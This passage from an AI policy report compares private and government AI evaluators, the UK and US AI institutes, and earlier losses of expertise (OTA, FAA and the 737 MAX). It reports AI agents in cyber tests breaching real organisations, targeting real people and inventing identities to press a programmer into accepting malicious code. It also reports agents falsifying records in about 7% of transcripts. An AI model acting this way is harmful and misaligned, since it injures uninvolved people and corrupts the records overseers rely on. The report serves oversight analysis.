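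Embedding an evaluator would probably work better than short visits, as both Anthropic's work with government testers in 2025 and the Hugging Face investigation suggest. An embedded evaluator might also have heard about the June alert while there was still time to stop the tests.

American bank regulators similarly keep examiners in the offices of the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government and have a legal right to see the banks' records. A private evaluator at an AI company would have only the rights in its contract, which the company could decline to renew. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also start to share their assumptions. The pledge will be worth much more if the evaluators can publish critical findings without the company's approval, and if someone other than the company chooses them.

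### How private and government evaluators compare

| | Private evaluators | The institute |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No legal limit | $195,200 maximum for most staff in 2025, before bonuses |
| Speed | METR and Redwood published four weeks after agreeing terms | Published on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after its release, but replacing staff takes months |
| Access | Whatever the company grants | Whatever the company grants, under agreements with five companies |
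| Secret information | Only with government clearance and sponsorship | Can test in classified settings |
| Funding | Donations, or fees from the companies they assess | About $10 million a year of public money |
| Freedom to publish | The company may insist on redactions | Administration officials may stop publication |
| Can a company refuse? | Yes | Yes, unless Congress changes the law |

Private evaluators' clearest advantage is in hiring, because federal pay limits and the institute's citizenship rule don't apply to them. But the largest AI companies can still pay more than a non-profit.

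In 2026, private evaluators working with a company's permission published more freely than the public institute, the reverse of what most people would expect. METR and Redwood published a detailed and often unflattering account of OpenAI's models, while officials had stopped the institute from publishing assessments of American models. This is a strong argument against giving any government office a monopoly on testing. But the intrusion was already public knowledge when OpenAI agreed to the investigation, and a company might be much less open about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

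Funding is a harder problem for the accord's auditors than for METR, which does not take payment for this kind of assessment. A company that dislikes its auditor's report can hire a more agreeable auditor the next year, and the auditor knows this before writing the report.

Companies can turn away any evaluator without legal powers, but refusing the government is riskier, since in June it showed that it could block a model. The government can also give way to industry. A draft of the June executive order proposed 90 days for reviewing models, PPC Land reported, but after the industry objected, the signed version allowed 30.

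The institute's advantage is greatest on secret subjects such as nuclear weapons. METR needs no classified knowledge to study how an agent behaves.

### When the test is the accident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test meant to make OpenAI's models safer. Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in July, when it said its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By the end of September it had disclosed four cases, and Meta had also reported a testing incident, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

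Using outside evaluators doesn't remove this danger. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* mentions other incidents involving UK AISI and Irregular, a private testing contractor, which OpenAI said were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Cyber testers often need a model with its safeguards off, so each new organisation that does this work is another place from which an agent might escape. A mistake in its network settings could harm people who never agreed to take part. Somebody should therefore check every evaluator's security, whether it is a government laboratory or a contractor, before it receives a dangerous model.

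### What private evaluators would still need from government

The case for doing without the institute is stronger than its defenders sometimes admit. METR and Redwood explained the year's most prominent AI incident within weeks, and the institute played no visible part. Private evaluators also have a reason to be careful, because they depend on their reputations. If companies accepted several such evaluators and let them publish, the public might learn more than it now does from the government.

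That arrangement would still need common standards. If each company hires its own auditor to check its own set of controls, a good report on one company can't be compared with a good report on another. Under the accord, the companies are to meet and develop the standards themselves. They have the best technical knowledge, but they would also be deciding how strict their own audits are.

Financial auditing is a useful precedent. Private firms audit companies' accounts, and the companies pay them to do it. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, once chaired that commission (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*), so he knows the model well. NIST also has relevant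 experience, because it accredits private laboratories that test other products.

Badly written accreditation rules could do harm. A long list of formal requirements would favour large consulting firms over small research groups, and a fixed set of tests would soon be out of date. Officials would do better to examine an evaluator's independence, competence and security, and let it change its methods.

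The government also needs people who can understand the reports. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, but they might have missed a more skilful one. An official might wrongly dismiss the evidence as worthless, or ignore the falsifications. Someone has to know enough to ask how the investigators looked for falsification, and to notice that their agreement excluded OpenAI's repairs. Reports from an evaluator less candid about its limits would take even more expertise to understand.

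Checking the audit reports would not need a large staff. If each of the six companies produced two reports a year, and two specialists spent three weeks checking each one, the work would take 72 person-weeks, or fewer than two full-time employees. But those specialists would have to keep testing new models themselves. Otherwise, within a year or two, they would be relying on the auditors to tell them which questions to ask. This danger is familiar from aviation, where the regulator delegated much of its checking to manufacturers.

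## The British institute as a comparison

Britain has avoided that dependence by paying for a large team of its own testers. UK AISI was set up in the same month as the American institute and tests models from many of the same companies. It can't approve or ban a model either, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explained in August 2026. It therefore gives some idea of what the American institute could do with more money and staff. A cheaper option would be for the United States to close its own office and read the British results.

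### Money, staff and place in government

ABC News put the American institute's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget, though the true share is probably a little smaller. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* gave UK AISI's annual budget as about £66 million and its 2025 government grant as £240 million. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million), £66 million is about $89 million, nearly nine times the American figure.

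The gap will soon grow, because the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million in October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period the money covers. If the government spread it over three years on top of the existing budget, UK AISI would have about £106 million a year, or 14 times what the American institute gets.

UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy and operations teams, though some pages of its website still give an older figure of "over 30". The America First Policy Institute estimated that the American institute had 20 to 30 full-time employees of all kinds. The two institutes therefore differ less in staff than in budget. If UK AISI has 100 technical employees, its budget is almost $900,000 for each of them, so much of it must go on computing, research grants and other staff.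 The American institute has about $400,000 per employee and probably spends most of that on pay.

UK AISI competes for specialists with Google DeepMind, which is also based in London, so it can't rely on civil service pay to attract them. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, offered "direct lines" to the prime minister's office and a place in the world's largest and best-funded team of its kind.

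It also advertises its staff's experience at AI companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, once led OpenAI's governance team. In Washington, according to press accounts, Collin Burns lost the directorship within days because he had worked at Anthropic.

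UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website. That may be changing, since a House of Commons committee's September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), was addressed to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a newly merged department. UK AISI has been close to the head of government for some time. In August 2025 Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser and split her week between that job and UK AISI, reporting directly to him and the science secretary, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025).

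That closeness has not stopped UK AISI from publishing, which weakens the argument that moving the American institute closer to the White House must silence it.

| | UK AISI | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £66 million ($89 million), before the new money | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | 20 to 30 full-time employees in all |
| Leadership, late 2026 | Two directors | Acting head, who also runs NIST |
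| Can it compel a company to give access? | No | No |
| New public assessments of American models since June 2026 | Yes | Apparently none |

### The 32-step attack

UK AISI's cyber tests show what this capacity produces. The institute began with the kind of hacking-competition challenges that both institutes used in 2024. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and hardly ever included the monitoring that a real defender would use. The team therefore started to build "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from one end to the other.

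One of these, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step attack on a company network that the two institutes later used to test Kimi K3. The model starts with access to the network, explores it, breaks into one machine after another, and finally takes over all of it.

In April 2026 UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported ten attempts by each of the leading models, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, and it did so three times. The table compares the April averages with those from the joint test in July.

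| Model | Results published | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | July 2026 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese, open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 |
| Best American models | July 2026 | 28.5 |

The attempts were more uneven than the averages suggest. If Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished all 32 on three attempts, it averaged only about 18 on the other seven, not far ahead of Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Counting steps helps because it records how far the model got even when it failed.

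UK AISI qualified its April result because the network had no active defenders or defensive software, and a model wasn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The staff concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. They also thought it would have done better with more tokens, since it was still making progress near the limit. It failed on a second range, which included industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

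By July the best models were completing almost 90% of the steps, and the range could no longer distinguish well between them. UK AISI had said in April that it would build networks with real defences. On 1 December it published results from one, "Zero Energy", which it had built with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the design.

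Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, which simulates a company that does sensitive research. The company has separate networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. It encrypts or signs internal traffic and runs protective software on its computers. The testers did not plant a way in. They gave each model a computer connected to the network but no passwords, and told it to take control of the research network's Windows machines.

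GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models devised experiments, combined what they learned from different machines and wrote their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

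UK AISI's report lists many limitations of its test. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the company used no cloud services, which is now unusual. The report also discloses that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, which probably made the task easier.

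Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British companies' networks unaided, though he did not think the result proved that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by four to six months, so he expected open-weight models of comparable ability during 2027. He told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

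Computing is a small part of the cost of such a test. The larger expense is staff who can design a realistic network, notice when it has become too easy, and replace it within months. An office of 20 to 30 people with a dozen other duties would struggle to spare them.

UK AISI also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. In February 2026 it chose its first 60 projects, and new partners raised the fund to £27 million.

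The institute's most influential document may have been *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, in which de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned him on 30 November about companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. According to Inc. Russia, they also warned that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn late what those models can do. They admitted that many of their figures came from the companies.

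Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee that day and asked UK AISI to publish it. During those months, the American institute published no comparable warning, and its officials were reportedly being drawn into the White House.

### Access to American models

Companies voluntarily give UK AISI unreleased models. It deals with them directly, so its access doesn't depend on the American institute. The public can't easily tell how complete that access is. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had provided their latest models, the minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

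Events in September showed that UK AISI also needs the White House's tolerance. After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a committee in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. That does not fully explain why UK AISI lacked access because, as Ticong pointed out, the institute had tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also limited that model to selected American organisations.

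Later that month a British official confirmed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models first, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior American official defended the request as the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, had already described the June executive order, with its early preview for the American government, as part of a wider move to treat access to frontier models as a security matter.

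The administration seems to have withdrawn the request within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) is a Reuters summary of a *Telegraph* report. Neither the White House nor the two companies had commented.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the American institute had no visible part in making or dropping it. UK AISI's agreements would therefore survive if the American institute closed. But Britain would lose the American office that best understands its work, and so is most likely to argue for sharing the next time someone in Washington objects.

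### UK AISI's own difficulties

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and changed its remit. DSIT's official announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a new team and a narrower remit. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he argued that the staff were scientists and shouldn't decide what counts as discrimination.

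The American administration had similar complaints about bias, but it told its institute to advocate for industry as well as test AI. Britain gave UK AISI more work on crime and still let it study how AI could escape human control.

There seems to be no public count of UK AISI staff who have left for AI companies, although its leaders' careers show how easily people move between the two. Its leadership has also changed. In June 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ. De Zoete held the post by September and shared it with Nate Burnikell by November. Leung stepped back at the end of September for personal reasons and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay on as vice-chair, so UK AISI kept some of her knowledge.

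UK AISI's independence is also open to question. The British government announced an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth the same day it renamed the institute. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services help fund the Alignment Project, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised up to £200 million in model credits to a separate British biosecurity laboratory. UK AISI needs these companies' models and the government wants their investment, so officials have two reasons to avoid conflict with them.

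So far the published work does not suggest that they have softened it. In the summer UK AISI disclosed that agents in its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and it attributed almost all of the behaviour to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* describes the worst case, in which an agent invented online identities to press a programmer into accepting malicious code. The disclosure embarrassed UK AISI as much as Anthropic, because the institute's own test environment had failed to contain the agents.

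In September, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that UK AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. An office that can only advise may look inadequate once politicians want somebody to stop a dangerous release.

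### Differences that money doesn't explain

The Institute for Progress's plan would give the American institute up to $84 million a year, almost as much as UK AISI's present budget. The institute would still need time to become comparable to UK AISI, because it would have to recruit at least 70 technical specialists under rules that make hiring slow.

Political support has also been steadier in Britain. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded UK AISI, the Labour government elected in 2024 kept it, and Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, has raised its funding. A candidate for a job there can reasonably expect it to exist in two years, while candidates for jobs at the American institute have had less reason to expect that since February 2025.

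The budgets don't cover the same things either. The American figure leaves out what the National Security Agency and the national laboratories spend on AI testing, and UK AISI likewise gets help from the NCSC. The American institute also has to promote industry's interests abroad, so it can't spend all of its small budget on testing. The clearest difference between the two in 2026 was that the British institute was free to publish on American models. Giving the American institute the same freedom would have cost the US government almost nothing.

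### Relying on British results

Relying on an ally is a better option than it first appears, because UK AISI's published results are free and cover the models that matter most to Americans. In early December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would open UK AISI's expertise to other countries. An American official could, for example, learn a great deal from the Zero Energy report about whether the latest models can break into a company's network.

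Secrecy is a smaller obstacle with Britain than with most countries. Britain and the United States have shared information about nuclear weapons since a 1958 agreement, and the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which works closely with the National Security Agency. But American weapons scientists would still need engineers to run each model for them, and if those engineers worked for another government, some agencies would probably refuse to take part.

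The two governments also want different things tested. UK AISI works with the Home Office on AI-made images of child sexual abuse and with the NCSC on threats to British networks. Its remit excludes freedom of speech, so it is poorly suited to testing Chinese models for the propaganda and censorship that worry some members of Congress. Washington could request a test but not order one, so if the White House had to decide within days whether to block a model, it would have to wait for a foreign institute with other work to do.

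The administration's policy is the largest obstacle to relying on UK AISI. In June it stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and in September it wanted American testers to see new models before British testers. Relying on UK AISI would mean sending Britain the most dangerous models first. The October change in policy makes that more plausible, but a White House that reversed itself within three weeks could do so again, and would then cut off its own source of information.

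Relying on Britain would also give Britain more influence over standards. UK AISI plans to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, as well as draft voluntary standards for developers. The Trump administration wants the United States to lead on standards, but without its own technical office, the country would be responding to British drafts on how to test mostly American companies.

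Both countries would lose a partner for joint tests, which they have run since the evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the most recent published joint test, of Kimi K3. UK AISI could have run that test alone, but a second team with its own tasks can catch a faulty setting or a misleading score before either government acts on it. UK AISI would struggle to find another partner with the same access to American models.

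## Two earlier losses of government expertise

American officials have relied on outside technical judgment before. In 1995 Congress closed its science and technology advice office because it expected other bodies to do the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft, kept its engineers but let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Neither case closely matches the AI institute, but both are old enough to show the consequences and how long they took to fix.

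### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because members were tired of depending on the president's experts. During the debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

OTA was small for a federal agency but much larger than the AI institute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA's budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995. That is $33.4 million in 2019 dollars, more than three times what the institute gets. The law limited OTA to 143 staff in its last decade, though it also hired many contractors. It produced about 750 reports and shorter papers in a little over 20 years.

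A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set OTA's policies and appointed its director. Committee chairs could request a study. OTA's staff then collected evidence, consulted outside experts and interested groups, sent a draft out for review, and set out options without recommending one. The law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so its staff relied on evidence that others had produced.

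The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* gives an example from 1980, when Congress considered requiring manufacturers to put chemical markers in explosives so that police could trace them after a bombing. The manufacturers said the markers would be expensive and ineffective. OTA found that the markers could help the police, but it also raised real doubts about their safety and the cost of tracing them. Congress dropped the idea, as the manufacturers wanted, but it had better grounds for doing so than their claims.

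### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of the House in 1994 for the first time in 40 years and set out to shrink the government, including Congress. Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, admitted that it had "done a good job" and had "solid professionals", but he argued that the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) and the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work. Physics Today called the vote "a political gesture".

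Critics also complained that OTA was slow and biased. The charge of slowness was fair, since a full study could take 18 months or more and Congress sometimes voted before it appeared. Bias is harder to judge. Conservatives particularly resented a study that cast doubt on President Reagan's planned missile shield. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls but accused at least one of its divisions of putting discrediting the shield ahead of balanced analysis. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director defended the study, though Heritage thought they were already unsympathetic to missile defence.

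Most of OTA's users seem to have been satisfied. The New Republic cites a 1990 survey in which half the congressional staff who responded called OTA very useful and none called it "not useful". A 1993 study by the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings found that members of both parties considered it highly credible.

Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, tried to preserve the team's work by moving it to the Congressional Research Service with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million a year instead of $22 million. Senate appropriators objected that a merger would harm the Research Service, and the plan did not become law. Congress eliminated the whole team to save about $22 million a year.

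However, Congress never repealed the 1972 law. OTA still legally exists but has no money, staff or board, so the statute alone did not keep it working.

### What Congress lost

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, provides the best evidence on the effects of OTA's closure. They collected data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared how committees that had relied heavily on information produced inside Congress and committees that had relied on it less changed after the closure. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any difference in how they changed is an effect of losing OTA.

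Ban and colleagues found a "drastic drop" in the number of technical and scientific witnesses invited by the committees that lost the most. A plausible explanation is that a committee needs some expertise of its own to know which specialist to call and what to ask. If so, outside experts complement in-house experts more than they replace them, which weakens the argument that Congress could simply turn to universities.

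The study may overstate the effect of OTA's closure. The new majority cut other congressional resources at the same time, and those cuts may have fallen hardest on the committees that had used OTA most. A drop in scientific witnesses also doesn't prove that Congress passed worse laws.

Committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and OTA's closure in 1995 can't explain all of that decline. Bruce Bimber, a political scientist, told The Washington Spectator that closing OTA had helped clear the way for an anti-science mood in the Republican party. That is possible, but nobody has measured the effect, and such a large political change must have had many causes.

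Representative Vern Ehlers, a Republican who saw the value of an office like OTA, said at a 2006 hearing that members had managed without one "not particularly well, but not particularly badly either", the American Institute of Physics reported. At the same hearing, Representative Rush Holt, a Democrat, recalled that Congress had expected to get its technical advice from hearings, the Congressional Research Service and experts in members' districts. Congress used the National Academies more at first, but that use soon fell back to its earlier level.

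Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* argued in 2026 that members and staff who lack technical knowledge also get information from briefings sponsored by AI companies. Closing OTA left Congress with fewer people who could judge which advice to believe, although it still received plenty.

### Thirty years of rebuilding

GAO, which audits the government for Congress, gradually took over much of OTA's work. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's history and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025).

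| Year | Step | Years after the vote to close OTA |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | GAO publishes its first technology assessment, a pilot study on biometrics and border security | 7 |
| 2008 | GAO hires its first chief scientist; Congress provides $2.5 million for assessments | 13 |
| 2019 | GAO creates a dedicated science and technology team, with 49 staff | 24 |
| 2025 | GAO expects the team to reach 175 staff | 30 |

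The delay was mostly political. For years Congress gave GAO small sums, or instructions without money, and in 2004 the House rejected a proposal to spend $30 million on a technology assessment centre at GAO. Once Congress clearly supported a larger team, GAO more than tripled the team's size in about six years. A government may therefore take decades to decide to rebuild an office, even though the rebuilding itself can be done in years.

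By early 2025 the team had published 32 full assessments since 2019 and was answering some questions within 24 hours, which partly addressed the old complaint about slowness. It also had more staff than OTA was ever allowed to employ directly, though some audit federal science programmes.

It is less certain whether GAO's work is as good as OTA's. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that Congress had asked to study the matter, found four gaps in the scientific support available to members of Congress. It also heard differing opinions on whether GAO's assessments matched OTA's, according to Physics Today. GAO says it has "substantially closed" the gaps, but that is its assessment of its own work. Persons also defended the agency against a critic of Congress's technical capacity while he was GAO's chief scientist.

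Being part of a large agency has not protected the new team from the threat of budget cuts. The House spending bill for 2026 proposed $415.4 million for GAO, about half of what it had received the year before, according to the National Taxpayers Union. GAO officials warned that the agency's technology assessment work could disappear, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need for Office of*. Congress kept the budget flat instead. But Brown (2026) told senators in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that GAO's 2027 request would pay for 10.2% fewer staff across the agency than it had in late 2024.

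All attempts to revive OTA itself have failed so far. Agres reported that Holt, one of two physicists then in Congress, had introduced a bill to do so by 2001. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final spending law left it out. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has introduced several bills since then, most recently on 29 October 2026 with Jay Obernolte, who also wants to establish the AI institute in law. Their bill would create an office that must answer members' technical questions within 14 days, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. But it specifies no funding, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*.

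Congress can revive an agency after defunding it. In 1995 it also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their procedures, and it restarted the conference in 2009 with $1.5 million. OTA's longer absence may have made its return harder, because GAO had grown and opponents could argue more convincingly than Packard could in 1995 that OTA would duplicate existing work.

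### How far OTA resembles the AI institute

Both offices were small and technical, had no power to regulate, and had influence only if somebody listened to them. Critics who often respected their staff accused both of duplication and political bias. An official who wanted to close the institute could repeat Packard's argument almost word for word and say that NIST's other AI measurement programmes would take over. The spending package for 2026 required at least $55 million for those programmes, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

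OTA's experience suggests asking the proposed successor what work it will drop to make room and who will fund the new work. GAO received no budget for OTA's work in 1995, and GAO's first assessment came seven years later.

The most important difference is that OTA never tested anything. It had no unreleased products to protect and no agreements with companies to renegotiate, so another research office could learn its method from its published reports. A successor to the AI institute would also have to get access to models and learn to run them.

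OTA's work also stayed useful longer than AI tests do. After the 2001 anthrax attacks, members of Congress used a report on biological weapons that OTA had published in 1993. An eight-year-old test of an AI model would be almost useless today. Congress could use the 1993 report only because OTA had published it, and if the institute closed now, the public would have no similar record of its unpublished tests.

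OTA also had stronger rights to information than the institute has. Federal agencies had to help it when asked, and its board could issue subpoenas by majority vote.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

The FAA has the legal powers that both of those offices lacked. Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must show the FAA that the design meets the agency's safety rules, a process called certification. The FAA can refuse a certificate, demand data and ground an aircraft already in service.

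The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it delegates many of the checks. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a manufacturer chooses some of its own employees to make certain findings on the FAA's behalf. The company pays and manages them, and the FAA oversees the arrangement. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and delegation lets the FAA spend its time on the riskiest features, but the FAA has to understand a design well enough to identify those features.

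The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On two flights, less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly and the pilots could not recover. The crashes killed all 346 people on board, and regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, NBC Bay Area reported.

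### What the investigators found

In February 2021 the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General published its audit of the certification. The auditors found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, when it had already certified the aircraft. In *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737*, Gates (2021) dated the missed flaws to the certification work of 2015 and 2016.

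The auditors also found that engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing were struggling to balance certifying designs themselves with supervising Boeing's delegated staff. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) described the agency's engineering resources as limited. Boeing's arrangement did not ensure that the delegated employees were independent enough, and the FAA had not yet begun to focus its oversight on the greatest risks.

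The House Transportation Committee's investigation, which ended in September 2020, was harsher. It found that some of Boeing's delegated employees knew about problems and did not tell the FAA. It also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, a problem that hiring more experts would not have fixed. Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, called the certification process "deeply flawed" in a statement from the House Transportation Committee Democrats (2021).

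### How much was due to lost expertise

Boeing made the MCAS software depend on a single sensor, a decision that did not result from weak government expertise. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that its employees had deceived the FAA about the system. A larger team of FAA engineers might have been deceived too.

The FAA's guidance was another cause. The auditors concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the guidance did not properly address new technology in an old aircraft model. Poor communication worsened the problem. Delegation itself is harder to blame, because the FAA had relied on it for decades while maintaining what the auditors called an excellent safety record.

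The shortage of expertise probably mattered most because it removed a chance to catch Boeing's mistake. An engineer with enough time and a full description of MCAS could have asked what would happen if the sensor failed. The FAA had the legal right to refuse the certificate, but its staff did not know they had a reason to.

### The 2020 reform and the time it took

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The agency must now approve each employee a manufacturer chooses for delegated work, and managers may not put improper pressure on those employees. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The Act also authorised money for the FAA to hire more engineers and specialists in subjects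 such as software and human factors, the study of how people use machines.

Two months later the auditors made 14 further recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that the agency had addressed many of the weaknesses. But a panel of experts set up under the Act found in February 2024 that Boeing's managers still had opportunities to retaliate against delegated employees, for example through their pay. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of the 14 recommendations as open, including an update to the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft.

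Boeing and the FAA got the aircraft flying again in 20 months, but the system that approved it is still not fully repaired more than seven years after the second crash. The FAA had advantages that a new AI office would lack, such as established safety rules, decades of accident records, and many experienced staff who could train recruits.

### How far the FAA resembles the AI institute

The institute depends on companies' knowledge much as the FAA depended on Boeing's. An AI developer knows how it trained a model and which tests went badly, and the institute's testers may learn only what the developer tells them. The auditors that AI companies are to hire under the White House accord would resemble Boeing's delegated employees, because the company would choose and pay them. Using outsiders is an improvement, but the FAA at least had the right to supervise the people who checked designs on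 its behalf.

The largest difference between the institute and the FAA is legal power. The institute can't block a model, so it couldn't have made the FAA's mistake of approving a dangerous product. The FAA had the power to block the 737 MAX and still certified it. The institute would therefore need enough specialists to use any new powers well, though supporters of a stronger institute sometimes treat the powers themselves as the solution.

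A failure in AI testing could also be harder to detect than one in aircraft certification. After each 737 MAX crash, investigators had wreckage and flight recorders, and within months they traced the accidents to a particular piece of software. If a criminal used an AI model to plan a cyberattack, the victim might never learn that a model was involved, or which one. The government could go years without discovering that its testers had missed something.

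## The bills that would make the institute permanent

Members of Congress put forward four main proposals in 2026 to establish the AI institute by law, but none would guarantee it any money. The institute could end up like the Office of Technology Assessment, which still exists in law but has no money or staff. Three of the proposals would also expire within six years, so they would not make the institute permanent.

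- Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* on 26 February.
- Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) on 27 April. Bill Sponsor's *H. R. 8516* (2026) lists Jay Obernolte as his co-sponsor.
- Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June. It was a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill.
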